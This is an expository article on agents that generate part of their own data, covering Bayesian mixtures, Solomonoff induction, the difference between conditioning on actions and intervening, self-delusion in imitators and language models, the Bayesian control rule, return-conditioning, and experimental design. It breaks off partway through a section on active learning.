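# Learning by acting: from sequence prediction to choosing interventions

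## How does acting on a sequence differ from predicting it?

Learning by acting is the study of systems that produce part of their own data. It draws on two older subjects, sequence prediction and reinforcement learning. In sequence prediction, a learner watches symbols arrive one at a time, such as daily weather reports or the letters of a text, and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol without influencing which one comes. In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions, receives observations and rewards in return, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. The theory of prediction is the more complete of the two, but combining an excellent predictor with a rule for picking actions only partly solves the agent's problem. The agent's own actions make up every second symbol of the sequence it learns from, and a symbol it chose itself does not carry the same evidence as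 one that arrived from outside.

### Predicting with a mixture of hypotheses

A Bayesian predictor starts from a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis P assigns a probability P(x) to every finite sequence x, and each has a positive starting weight w(P), with the weights adding up to one. The predictor's own probability for x is the weighted average

ξ(x) = Σ w(P) · P(x), summed over all hypotheses P.

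This average is a Bayesian mixture. After we observe x, Bayes' rule changes the weight of each hypothesis P from w(P) to w(P) · P(x) / ξ(x), so hypotheses that gave x a high probability gain weight and the rest lose it. Suppose the only hypotheses are "the coin is fair" and "the coin always lands heads", each with weight 1/2. After three heads, the always-heads hypothesis has weight 8/9, and the mixture gives a fourth head a probability of 17/18. A single tail would permanently reduce the weight of the always-heads hypothesis to zero.

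No term in the sum is negative, so the mixture ξ gives every sequence at least w(P) times the probability that P gives it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) calls this property dominance and defines it as the existence of a constant c > 0 such that ξ(x) ≥ c · P(x) for every sequence x. Nearly every guarantee in the field depends on it.

Suppose the true hypothesis, P, predicts one particular infinite sequence with certainty. Whenever the mixture's most probable next symbol is wrong, the mixture had given the right symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so its probability for the sequence so far at least halves. By dominance, that probability never drops below w(P), the starting weight of P. If w(P) is 1/1024, the mixture can therefore make at most ten mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

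### Solomonoff induction

Which hypotheses belong on the list? Ray Solomonoff's answer, from 1964, was every computable one. Fix a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it the results of fair coin flips as its program. The probability M(x) that its output begins with x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits and a minimal program has no superfluous bits at its end. The programs are the hypotheses. A program that is twenty bits longer than another starts with about a millionth of its weight, which builds in a preference for simple explanations, yet no program that fits the data ever drops out. Leike cites a proof that the same M is also a mixture over probabilistic hypotheses, each with a weight proportional to 2^(−K(P)), where K(P) is the length of the shortest description of P.

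Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total error of this predictor is finite. Hutter gives a version for binary sequences in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The true process, μ, may be random but must be computable. The error at each step is the squared difference between M's probability for the next bit and the true probability. The expected errors, summed over infinitely many steps, total less than ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant that depends only on the choice of universal computer. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this bound is about 350 plus the constant. Because the sum is finite, its terms must shrink towards zero, so M's predictions converge on the true probabilities. The learner doesn't need to know anything about μ in advance except that it is computable.

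The constant can be large, as Leike points out, so the theorem guarantees little about the first hundred or thousand symbols. The theorem also cannot drop the assumption that μ is computable. For any predictor, there is a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the predictor assigns lower probability, so the predictor errs at every step, except where there are ties.

M also comes at a price: no program can compute it. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general test identifies them, so a computer can only approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes the resulting next-symbol probabilities as limit computable. A program can output guesses that eventually settle on the right number, but with no known rate, so nobody can tell how close the current guess is. For a pure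 forecaster this is a practical nuisance. For an agent it is a problem of principle, because an agent that picks its actions with the help of M may behave in a way that no hypothesis on M's list describes. (Reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs which may consult the same device, are one proposed repair.)

### A sequence with two authors

In the interactive setting, the agent sends out an action a₁, the environment returns a percept e₁ (an observation together with a reward), the agent sends a₂, and so on. The history is everything exchanged so far. A policy π gives the probability of each action after each history, and an environment ν gives the probability of each percept after each history and action. Together they fix the probability of any history:

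π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

Half of these factors describe the world. The agent supplies the other half itself.

The π factors cancel when the agent uses Bayes' rule to compare candidate environments. The rule multiplies each environment's starting weight by the probability of the history, and the π factors are the same in every product. Only the percepts change the relative weights, while the actions count as the conditions under which the percepts arrived. Hutter accordingly builds a universal distribution over the agent's inputs alone, and calls the actions "pure spectators" in the convergence proofs. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, write this distribution as the probability of percepts given actions. Leike warns that this is not a conditional probability in the ordinary sense, because the actions are arguments of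 a function and there is no underlying joint distribution over actions and percepts.

The action factors cancel because we assume that every hypothesis contains the same π. If hypotheses instead make different predictions about the agent's actions, the factors no longer cancel, and we have to decide what an action is evidence of.

### Seeing a low reading and forcing one

The usual example is a barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A fall in air pressure lowers the mercury and shortly afterwards brings a storm, but the mercury doesn't affect the weather.

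Suppose the probability of a storm on any day is 0.2, and a barometer reads low with probability 0.9 when a storm is coming and 0.1 otherwise. Out of 1,000 days, 200 have storms, and the reading is low on 180 of them. It is also low on 80 of the 800 calm days. Someone who sees a low reading should therefore put the probability of a storm at 180/260, or about 0.69. If somebody instead forces the needle down every morning, the reading is low on all 1,000 days, but only 200 of them have storms, so a low reading leaves the probability of a storm at 0.2.

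The first calculation is conditioning: updating on an event as evidence about everything connected with it, its causes included. The second is an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes with a do-operator:

P(storm | reading = low) ≈ 0.69, but P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.2.

We can compute the second number mechanically. We first write the joint probability as the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes, here P(pressure) · P(reading | pressure) · P(storm | pressure). We then remove the factor for the variable that somebody set by hand, here P(reading | pressure), fix that variable at its new value, and leave the other factors unchanged. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this means erasing the arrows that point into the barometer.

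Using the recipe requires knowing which way the arrows point, and data on readings and storms cannot determine that. *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) uses the same two variables to show that a forecaster can do very well without knowing the causal direction, which matters only for predicting the effect of tampering. Suppose a rival theory says that the barometer controls the weather. Readings are low with probability 0.26, a low reading causes a storm with probability 0.69, and a high one does so with probability 0.03. Up to rounding, this theory reproduces every frequency in the 1,000 days, so a predictor loses nothing by believing it. But it also implies that forcing the needle down raises the chance of a storm to 0.69. A few weeks of forcing the needle would show that this is wrong, which even a century of observing only readings and storms could not do.

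The same gap exists in medicine, where the stakes are higher. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes the outcome if all patients with a given record took a drug (the interventional quantity) from the outcome among those who actually received it. If doctors reserve the drug for the sickest patients, it can look harmful in the records even if it helps everyone who takes it. Severity is then a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and its result. Confounders are most misleading when analysts can't observe them.

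The ordinary laws of probability are enough to handle actions. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a dog can press a button that raises the barometer reading whatever the air pressure is. If the model includes the button press as a variable, conditioning on "high reading, and the dog pressed" gives the right answer, because the press fully explains the reading, which then gives no information about pressure. This works as long as nothing that influences the press is also related to the weather. The learner can reach wrong conclusions when it keeps no record of what moved the needle, or when its hypotheses treat its own action as evidence of some hidden fact.

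An agent that predicts its own actions risks self-delusion, the error of taking its own action as evidence about a hidden variable that did not influence it. Ortega (2014), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, concludes that such an agent must keep actions and observations apart because they call for different updates of belief. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe two ways to update a mixture whose hypotheses cover both actions and percepts. Plain conditioning reweights the hypotheses after every action and every percept, while the do-operator reweights them only after percepts. Conditioning leads to self-delusion when the agent should have used the do-operator. Meulemans and colleagues still choose conditioning, partly because of what it allows when several similar agents have to predict one another.

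### What an agent gets to find out

The value of a policy in an environment, after a given history, is the reward that the policy can expect to collect from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less. An agent is Bayes-optimal if its policy has the highest value in its own mixture of environments, so the word "optimal" here is relative to what the agent believed at the start. (AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, is Bayes-optimal for a Solomonoff-style mixture.)

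A mixture has a grain of truth if its hypotheses include, with positive weight, the process that generates the data. Leike uses the phrase as another name for dominance, which that positive weight guarantees. Leike shows that, given a grain of truth, an agent's estimate of the value of any policy it follows converges to the true value. This guarantee is on-policy, meaning that it concerns the histories the agent's own behaviour produces. It does not extend to off-policy questions, which concern the histories that some other behaviour would produce.

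A forecaster eventually corrects a mistaken belief because the sequence keeps arriving whatever the forecaster thinks, but an agent's mistaken belief can keep it from seeing the data that would correct it. For example, an agent might choose between two slot machines, where the left pays 0.5 on average and the right pays 0.9. If the agent starts out expecting only 0.4 from the right machine, it may always play the left. Its forecasts of its own winnings will become as accurate as possible, but if its hypotheses treat the machines as unrelated, it will always expect 0.4 from the right one.

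### Belief, information and reward

A pure predictor only has to decide what to believe. An agent also has to answer two other questions, and the three are easy to confuse. Suppose a fisherman with the barometer earns 10 from a trip in calm weather, loses 20 in a storm, and earns nothing by staying ashore.

What should he believe after acting? If he pushed the needle down, 0.2. If he only looked and found it low, 0.69.

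One common measure of how much an action teaches is the expected drop in uncertainty, in bits. Leike describes agents that pursue this quantity and ignore reward. Looking at the barometer reduces the fisherman's uncertainty about the storm from 0.72 bits to an average of 0.36. Pushing the needle down doesn't reduce it at all and makes the barometer useless for the day.

If the sailor sails without checking the barometer, he earns 4 on average. If he checks it first and sails only on a high reading, he earns 6.8 on average, so checking is worth 2.8 to him. If the barometer is in a harbour office that charges 1 for a visit, he should go. If the office charges 3, visiting is still his most informative action, but he is better off sailing without it.

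## Why does a predictor mislead itself when it acts on its own predictions?

Suppose a model predicts an expert's actions very well, and we let it take the expert's place. At each step, we carry out the action the model predicts and add it to the history from which the model makes its next prediction. This can fail badly if the expert knew something that the model can't observe. The expert's actions were evidence of what the expert knew, and the model still treats the actions in its history as that kind of evidence, even though they are now its own predictions.

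### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give a minimal example. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement has probability 1/2. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert always opens that box. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, a the number of the box that the player opens, and o what the player finds. The probability of all three together is

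P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The first factor is 1/2. The second is 1 if a = θ and 0 otherwise, because the expert never picks the wrong box. The third makes the prize certain if a = θ and the frog certain if not.

A spectator who doesn't know θ can predict the expert's choice no better than a coin toss. But once the expert reaches for box 1, the spectator can conclude that the prize is there and predict with certainty, and always correctly, that the expert will find it.

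Now an imitator who doesn't know θ takes over. The model gives each box probability 1/2, so the imitator picks at random and happens to choose box 1. It then updates on this choice exactly as the spectator did:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 · 1) / (1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0) = 1.

The imitator now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, and would have done the same if it had picked box 2, although the true chance is 1/2. If a frog jumps out, the imitator has observed an event to which it assigned probability 0. Updating by Bayes' rule would then mean dividing zero by zero, so the update is undefined.

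The imitator's mistake is to use P(a | θ), which describes an informed expert, for a choice that came from a coin toss. The location of the prize did not influence the toss, so the imitator should treat its choice as an intervention. The probability of the choice is then the same for both values of θ and cancels. This leaves P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 1/2, and the predicted chance of a prize is also 1/2.

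We can compare the two methods after the box is open, where ∝ means "proportional to":

- conditioning on the action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Intervening removes only the factor P(a | θ) from the update, so an imitator learns nothing from having chosen its action. Because the factor for the outcome stays, an imitator that opens box 1 and finds a frog will still correctly conclude that the prize is in box 2.

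### When the delusion vanishes

The delusion arises only when there is a confounder, which here is the prize's location, θ. If the imitator can see θ, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction, because an action can't provide evidence about something already known. The two predictions also match if the expert's choices depend only on things the imitator can see.

Partial information helps too. If the frog croaks loudly enough, the imitator knows where the prize is before it chooses. Ortega and colleagues expect that in many practical problems, observations will be rich enough to reveal what the expert knew. They expect the most trouble where observations are ambiguous and the agent cannot collect more.

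As with the barometer, treating every action as an intervention with the do-operator gives the right answer only if we know which way the causal arrows point, and we can't learn that from records alone. Suppose the player instead names a box and a host then puts the prize in it. Records of this game look exactly like records of the expert, but here naming box 1 causes the prize to be there, so P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 1 and the imitator's confidence is justified.

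In practice the records usually contain even less information, because they leave out θ. They show a long series of experts opening boxes and finding prizes, and nothing in them indicates that a random choice could reveal a frog. Ortega and colleagues stress that the difficulty remains even if the records contain every possible sequence of events, so it isn't caused by a shortage of data. To imitate the expert safely, we need either hypotheses about what the expert knew or an expert who stays available during training and shows what they would have done in the learner's position.

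### A bandit with five arms

The delusion is complete after a single choice if the expert never errs, and builds up gradually if the expert is less reliable. Ortega and colleagues show the gradual buildup with a multi-armed bandit, a slot machine with several arms whose payout rates the player doesn't know. The best of its five arms pays with probability 0.75, and the other four each pay with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but sometimes errs, pulling it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

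Suppose an imitator pulls arm 3, which is not the best, and conditions on that pull as if an expert had made it. An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any other arm, rise sixfold. A payout then multiplies these odds by three, and a blank divides them by three. Even a pull that pays nothing therefore doubles the odds in favour of arm 3, so the imitator can lose on every pull and still become more confident that arm 3 is best. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the factor of six disappears, and because arm 3 comes up blank three times out of four, the odds fall over many pulls.

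The paper shows three runs of twenty rounds for each method. In one run with conditioning, the imitator pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won only 5 times. In another it settled mainly on a different wrong arm, and in the third it found the best one. With interventions, the imitator tried more arms at first, and over the last five rounds of each run it pulled the best arm in 14 of 15 rounds.

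Six runs can illustrate the effect but are too few for a statistical test. The printed runs are also more repetitive than the stated probabilities imply. An imitator that copies this expert should never pull any arm with a probability above 0.6, at any level of certainty, and at that rate a run with 19 identical pulls would be very rare. The argument about the odds doesn't depend on these runs.

### Deriving the Bayesian control rule

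The remedy comes from *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2010), which predates the example. The paper starts with a designer who doesn't know which of several environments the agent will face, but who has a suitable expert for each one. Each environment m has prior probability P(m). Its expert chooses action a after history h with probability P(a | m, h) and predicts outcome o with probability P(o | m, h, a). The designer must build a single agent that behaves as much as possible like the expert for whichever environment it faces.

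Ortega and Braun measure the difference between agent and expert by relative entropy. If an expert chooses actions with probabilities p and the agent uses probabilities q, the relative entropy is

Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) ), summed over all actions a.

This is the average number of extra bits we need to record the expert's actions with a code designed for q. It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. The designer adds this up over all steps, for both actions and outcomes, averages over the possible environments, and looks for the agent that minimizes the result.

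The first attempt uses ordinary probability throughout. For a given history h, only one part of the total depends on the agent's choice of q, namely

−Σ P(m | h) · P(a | m, h) · log q(a), summed over m and a.

A sum of this form is smallest when q(a) equals the average Σ P(m | h) · P(a | m, h) over the environments. The best agent is therefore a Bayesian mixture of the experts, with weights

w(m) ∝ P(m) · (product of all P(action | m, past)) · (product of all P(outcome | m, past, action)).

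The derivation treated the history as something the agent had only observed, so these weights include the probabilities of the agent's own past actions. As a result, the agent has the same delusion that makes the imitator certain it will get the prize.

In the second attempt, Ortega and Braun treat past actions as interventions when they average over histories. The minimisation goes through as before, but the action factors drop out of the weights:

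v(m) ∝ P(m) · (product of all P(outcome | m, past, action)).

The agent chooses its next action a with probability Σ v(m) · P(a | m, h). Ortega and Braun call this the Bayesian control rule. The weights v(m) change only when the agent observes an outcome.

An agent can easily follow the rule by drawing one environment at random according to the current weights v(m), acting as that environment's expert would, observing the outcome, updating the weights and drawing again. Choosing an environment first and then its expert's action gives every action exactly the probability that the rule requires. This procedure is Thompson sampling, a well-known method for bandits. Here it follows from a principle, so it doesn't need to be justified separately as a rule of thumb.

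For a bandit with unknown payout rates, the procedure takes a few lines of code. If all rates are equally likely at the start, the agent draws a rate for each arm from a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on the arm's wins and losses so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. A rarely tried arm has a wide distribution and sometimes produces the highest draw, so the agent keeps exploring without a separate rule for exploration.

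Ortega and Braun tested the Bayesian control rule on ten-armed bandits, in 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each. A strategy that usually pulled the arm with the best record, and occasionally a random one, plateaued at pulling the best arm only about 60% of the time. Gittins indices, which plan exploration in advance, did clearly better than the rule early on and about equally well in the end, but took several hours to compute.

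### When the rule finds the right expert

Does the agent eventually behave like the expert for its actual environment, m\*? To answer this, Ortega and Braun follow a running total for every rival m:

d(m) = Σ ln( P(outcome | m\*, past, action) / P(outcome | m, past, action) ), summed over all steps so far.

Each outcome that m\* predicted better than m raises the total d(m). The weight of m relative to m\* is its starting value times e^(−d(m)), so it goes to zero if d(m) grows without limit. This would almost fully explain convergence in pure prediction. When the agent acts, however, the growth of d(m) depends on what it does, because a rival can predict well under one policy and badly under another. Ortega and Braun therefore prove convergence for a finite number of environments under two conditions, boundedness and consistency.

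Boundedness requires that, with high probability, the actual total stays within some fixed distance of its expected value, over every selection of time steps and for every expert that might have been acting. Since the expected total never falls, whichever expert is in charge, the weight of the true environment then stays above some positive level. Without this condition, a run of misleading outcomes could reduce that weight to almost nothing. The agent would then hardly ever act as the right expert would, and it might need to do so to see the evidence that would restore the weight. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule*, describe boundedness as an ergodicity condition, meaning that long-run behaviour must not depend on chance events along the way.

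If a rival hypothesis makes the same predictions as m\* wherever the expert for m\* goes, consistency requires the rival's expert to end up acting in the same way. Evidence gathered there can never eliminate such a rival. For an example that violates consistency, suppose two hypotheses about a city agree about the centre and differ only about a distant suburb. Both experts stay in the centre, but one always takes the tram and the other always walks. The agent never learns which hypothesis is true, so it goes on mixing trams and walks forever. Ortega and Braun connect consistency with the sure-thing principle from decision theory, under which a difference that has no bearing on a choice should not affect it.

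The two conditions are sufficient for convergence, but they are stricter than the rule seems to need. An ordinary slot machine already violates boundedness, because a sum of n independent random terms typically differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to √n, which eventually exceeds any fixed bound. Ordinary bandits also violate consistency. Suppose the left arm pays 0.7 and the right arm 0.4, and a rival hypothesis gives 0.7 and 0.9. The rival's predictions are correct while the agent plays left, yet its expert plays right. The rule still works well here, because the agent sometimes plays right as long as the rival has any weight, and the poor payouts then reduce that weight. So the theorem doesn't explain the good results on bandits, though later convergence proofs for Thompson sampling cover much more general environments.

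Even when the Bayesian control rule converges, it can be very slow, because it doesn't maximize expected reward. A Bayes-optimal agent takes into account what it would learn from each action and how much that knowledge would later increase its reward. An agent that follows the Bayesian control rule considers only which expert is likely to be right. Ortega and Braun illustrate the resulting delay with two environments and two actions, A and B. In the first environment, taking action A k times in a row leads to a reward, and taking B at any point sends the agent back to the start. In the second, A and B swap roles.

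A Bayes-optimal agent tries A k times and then knows which environment it is in. The control rule starts with weights of 1/2 and 1/2, which don't change until a reward arrives, so the agent tosses a fair coin at every step. It needs about 2^k steps to get k identical actions in a row by chance, which is about a thousand for k = 10 and a million for k = 20. The deluded imitator would do well here if its first guess was right, because it would treat its first A as a reason to keep choosing A. The agent could instead keep the same expert for several steps before drawing again, but Ortega and Braun note that this also fails in some environments that change over time, for example if k keeps growing.

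### Asking what the winners did

A closely related error can arise from return-conditioning. In this method, we train a model on records of many people's choices and results to predict the action from the situation and the eventual return, meaning the total reward. We then ask the model what people did when the return was high. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, a 2021 system that applies the architecture of language models to sequences of returns, situations and actions.

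Say one action pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and another always pays 5. The gamble is worth 1 on average and the safe action 5. If 1,000 people split evenly between the two, about 50 of them win 10, and every one of those 50 gambled. The model therefore gives

P(gamble | return = 10) = 1.

The model recommends the gamble with complete confidence, but an agent that follows this advice earns 1 per round instead of 5. The calculation leaves out the 450 gamblers who won nothing, because we asked which action a lucky result implies when we needed to know what result each action leads to. More data won't help, because the model already infers the action correctly from the result.

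Ortega and colleagues count this as another form of self-delusion. Choosing a goal is an action, so it is not evidence about hidden facts, but a model that conditions on reaching the goal behaves as if the favourable facts were already established. In the example, conditioning on a return of 10 raises the model's estimate of the gamble's chance of paying from 0.1 to 1.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove in *You Can't Count on Luck* that, with unlimited data and a perfectly trained model, an agent can reliably reach a goal by conditioning on it if and only if the conditioning leaves the environment's own probabilities unchanged. The method is sound in a deterministic environment, because an action sequence that worked once will work again, but it is usually unsound where chance affects the return.

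Their repair, ESPER, sorts the recorded sequences into groups so that knowing the group doesn't help to predict the environment's random moves. It then replaces each return with the average for its group. In the example above, gambles would form a group with an average of 1 and safe choices a group with an average of 5, so a request for 5 would produce the safe choice. Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with ordinary return-conditioning and with CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action. A perfect score on each task is 1.

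| Task | Return-conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The fault went unnoticed for a while because most standard tests for such systems, including Atari games and simulated walking robots, are deterministic or nearly so. It is now well known. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that conditioning on a high return favours actions with a good best case over actions with a good average. The survey adds that the method finds the optimal policy only if the environment is close to deterministic or the requested return matches what an optimal policy would earn. In our example, requesting 5 works, but we would need to know already that 5 is the best available average.

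### Retraining on the agent's own games

Conditioning on success can mislead an agent even without luck, through its expectations about its own later moves. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, so that is the best plan. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses.

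Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win one time in four, because they need two more diamonds, while those who start with a heart win one time in two. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart. A model that conditions on winning also starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would play flawlessly after starting with a diamond. It chooses its first move as if the random players in its data would make the later ones, a problem Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence.

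The solution is to let the model play, record its games, train it on them and repeat. This model always wins after opening with a diamond, so the new data show a much higher win rate for that opening. In this game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on towards 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in finite games that end in a win or a loss, repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy if the starting policy gives every action some chance. Retraining wouldn't stop the gambler above from gambling, because if "winning" means a return of exactly 10, the gamble is the best way to win.

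The same treatment works on the original delusion, and a padlock game provides a direct test. The player flips switches until 15 of them match a secret code. Ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and five change at random. The experts in the training data know the full code, so the lock always opens once they have set the last switches. A small transformer trained on their games can learn the ten fixed digits but not the five random ones, and after guessing those five it predicts that the lock will open.

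Douglas and colleagues measured this false expectation as the relative entropy between the model's forecast of an open lock and the truth. It was 1.39 after training on the expert data, and fell to 0.18 after they trained the model further on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures. The share of locks that the model opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining corrected the model's expectations but did not teach it the missing digits, which no one had shown it. A model that learned from random play alone opened 0.05% of the locks, so the expert data were still valuable.

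The evidence on predictor-policy incoherence is more mixed. A model trained on all possible games of noughts and crosses, and conditioned on winning, raised its average score as first player from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining, but its measured incoherence did not decline steadily. The paper's theorem guarantees such a decline only in the limit.

### Language models that read their own output

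A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the text so far, including its own earlier output. It learned to do this from text by people who often knew things they didn't write down. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about a research paper, has no information about who wrote it, and guesses "Maxwell". A person who writes that Maxwell is the author has usually seen the title page. But once the model's guess is in its context, the model builds on it in the following sentences as if it had been written by someone who knew who the author was.

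Ortega and colleagues write out the correction for a short exchange. A user supplies the first word x₁, the model generates x₂, and the user supplies x₃. Let θ stand for whatever the human writers know and the model doesn't. A model that conditions on everything uses

P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₂ | θ, x₁) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂),

and it should leave out the third factor, P(x₂ | θ, x₁). The word x₂ still matters, because the user's reply x₃ is a reply to it. The practical difficulty is that the same word now calls for two different treatments, depending on who wrote it, and ordinary training on text teaches only one of them.

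This argument doesn't fully apply to current systems. An ideal Bayesian predictor learns nothing by thinking, so its own output gives it no new information. A real model has limited computation for each token. If it works through a long multiplication in writing, the result is new information, and the model should rely on it. So we can't simply tell a model to disregard what it has written. It would have to treat guesses and calculations differently, and the two may look the same in the text.

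Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that a model's own text, or text made to look like its own, can lead it into errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. They counted a new answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error did not automatically make later answers count as wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of earlier errors rose. This also happened with larger models, but not with models that reason at length before answering.

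When a model's context contains its own arithmetic mistakes, the text looks like the work of someone careless at sums, so the model continues in that style. We can describe this as a delusion about the author, though not quite accurately, because the model's past mistakes really are evidence of how reliable it is. The harm arises because the model's prediction of the next answer is also used as the answer.

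*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that wrong answers in the conversation led them to repeat the mistakes. Performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, even for strong models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Going from one repeated mistake to five reduced performance by at least another 14%. Errors that the user suggested also reduced performance. A user's suggestion is a genuine observation and deserves some weight, so part of the effect does not come from models mistaking their own actions for evidence.

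*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) separates the two sources more cleanly by keeping the error the same and changing only where it appears. It reports that models often leave an error uncorrected in their own output when they would correct it in text from outside. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across what *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes as 14 open models without special training in reasoning. The effect goes further than the theory predicts, because a model that merely conditioned on its own words would give them the same weight as anyone else's, and these models gave them more. *Self-Correction Bench* attributes this to training that contained few examples of self-correction. Forcing a model to continue with a word that signals a correction shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could correct themselves but rarely began to. *Cross-Context Review* recommends checking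 a model's work in a fresh session, where it appears as text from outside.

Recognising a mistake doesn't always undo its influence. *Contextual Drag* (2026) looks at models that correctly judged a draft in their context to be wrong. On a puzzle about combining numbers to make 24, the Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than without any draft. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did without one.

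A single sentence can be enough to mislead a model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about a move on a grid and added a sentence in which it seemed to check again and conclude that its second-choice move was correct. If the model had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested one. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. The sentence contained no new information about the grid, but it looked like the result of a second check, and a model that never trusted such sentences couldn't use its own reasoning.

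Unlike in the padlock experiment, the researchers in these language-model experiments did not withhold from the model a fact that the original writers knew. We therefore can't use the results to separate the effect of confounding from that of a habit of continuing the existing pattern. The remedies look similar in either case. Nam and colleagues trained models on conversations that already contained mistakes and rewarded them only for correct final answers. When given bad contexts, these models did 43% to 60% better than models trained the same way without the planted mistakes. As in the padlock experiment, the models had to learn from results that a confident statement in their own history may be false.

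## How much does a learner gain by choosing its own data?

An agent that treats its actions as interventions learns only from the outcomes that follow them, but it can choose actions whose outcomes will teach it a lot. Statisticians call this experimental design and have studied it since at least the 1930s. Sometimes a learner can get as much information from ten well-chosen observations as from a thousand random ones, but in other problems choosing barely reduces the number it needs.

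### Expected information gain

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a way to value experiments for someone who wants knowledge and has no decision to make. The learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis θ. The entropy of these probabilities,

H(θ) = −Σ P(θ) · log₂ P(θ),

measures the learner's uncertainty in bits. The expected information gain of an experiment x is the entropy now, minus the average entropy after the outcome y is in:

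EIG(x) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | x) · H(θ | y, x), summed over all outcomes y.

Suppose exactly one of a village's four wells is contaminated, and each is equally likely to be the one, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. The villagers can run only one test, which is reliable. They could test well 1 alone. A positive result (probability 1/4) would leave no uncertainty, and a negative one would leave three equally likely wells, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so the expected gain is 0.81 bits.

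They could also mix water from wells 1 and 2 and test the mixture. A perfect test would halve the possibilities, a gain of one bit. But if dilution makes the result wrong 10% of the time, 1.47 bits of uncertainty remain whatever the result, so the gain is only 0.53 bits. Testing the mixture is the better choice only if its error rate is below about 3%.

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give an equivalent formula that is often easier to use:

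EIG(x) = H(y | x) − Σ P(θ) · H(y | θ, x), summed over all hypotheses θ.

The expected information gain from a test is the uncertainty about its outcome minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner already knew which hypothesis was true. For the mixture, it is 1 bit minus the 0.47 bits due to the test's own errors, or 0.53 bits. The gain is large when each hypothesis makes a confident prediction and the predictions conflict. For this reason, *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) describes the method as looking for the question on which the remaining hypotheses disagree most.

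In a series of experiments, the learner can update its beliefs after each outcome and recalculate before choosing the next experiment. This takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to simulate many possible outcomes and work out what it would believe after each one. Rainforth and colleagues report that, with the basic simulation method, cutting the mean squared error of the estimate tenfold usually takes about 32 times as much computation, compared with ten times as much for an ordinary average. Newer methods train a neural network in advance to propose the next experiment. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) applies this idea to language models.

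### Ten labels or a thousand

In active learning, the learner has plenty of unlabelled items and tries to request as few labels as possible. Suppose the items lie on a line from 0 to 1, with negative items below an unknown threshold and positive items above it, and we want to locate the threshold to within 0.001.

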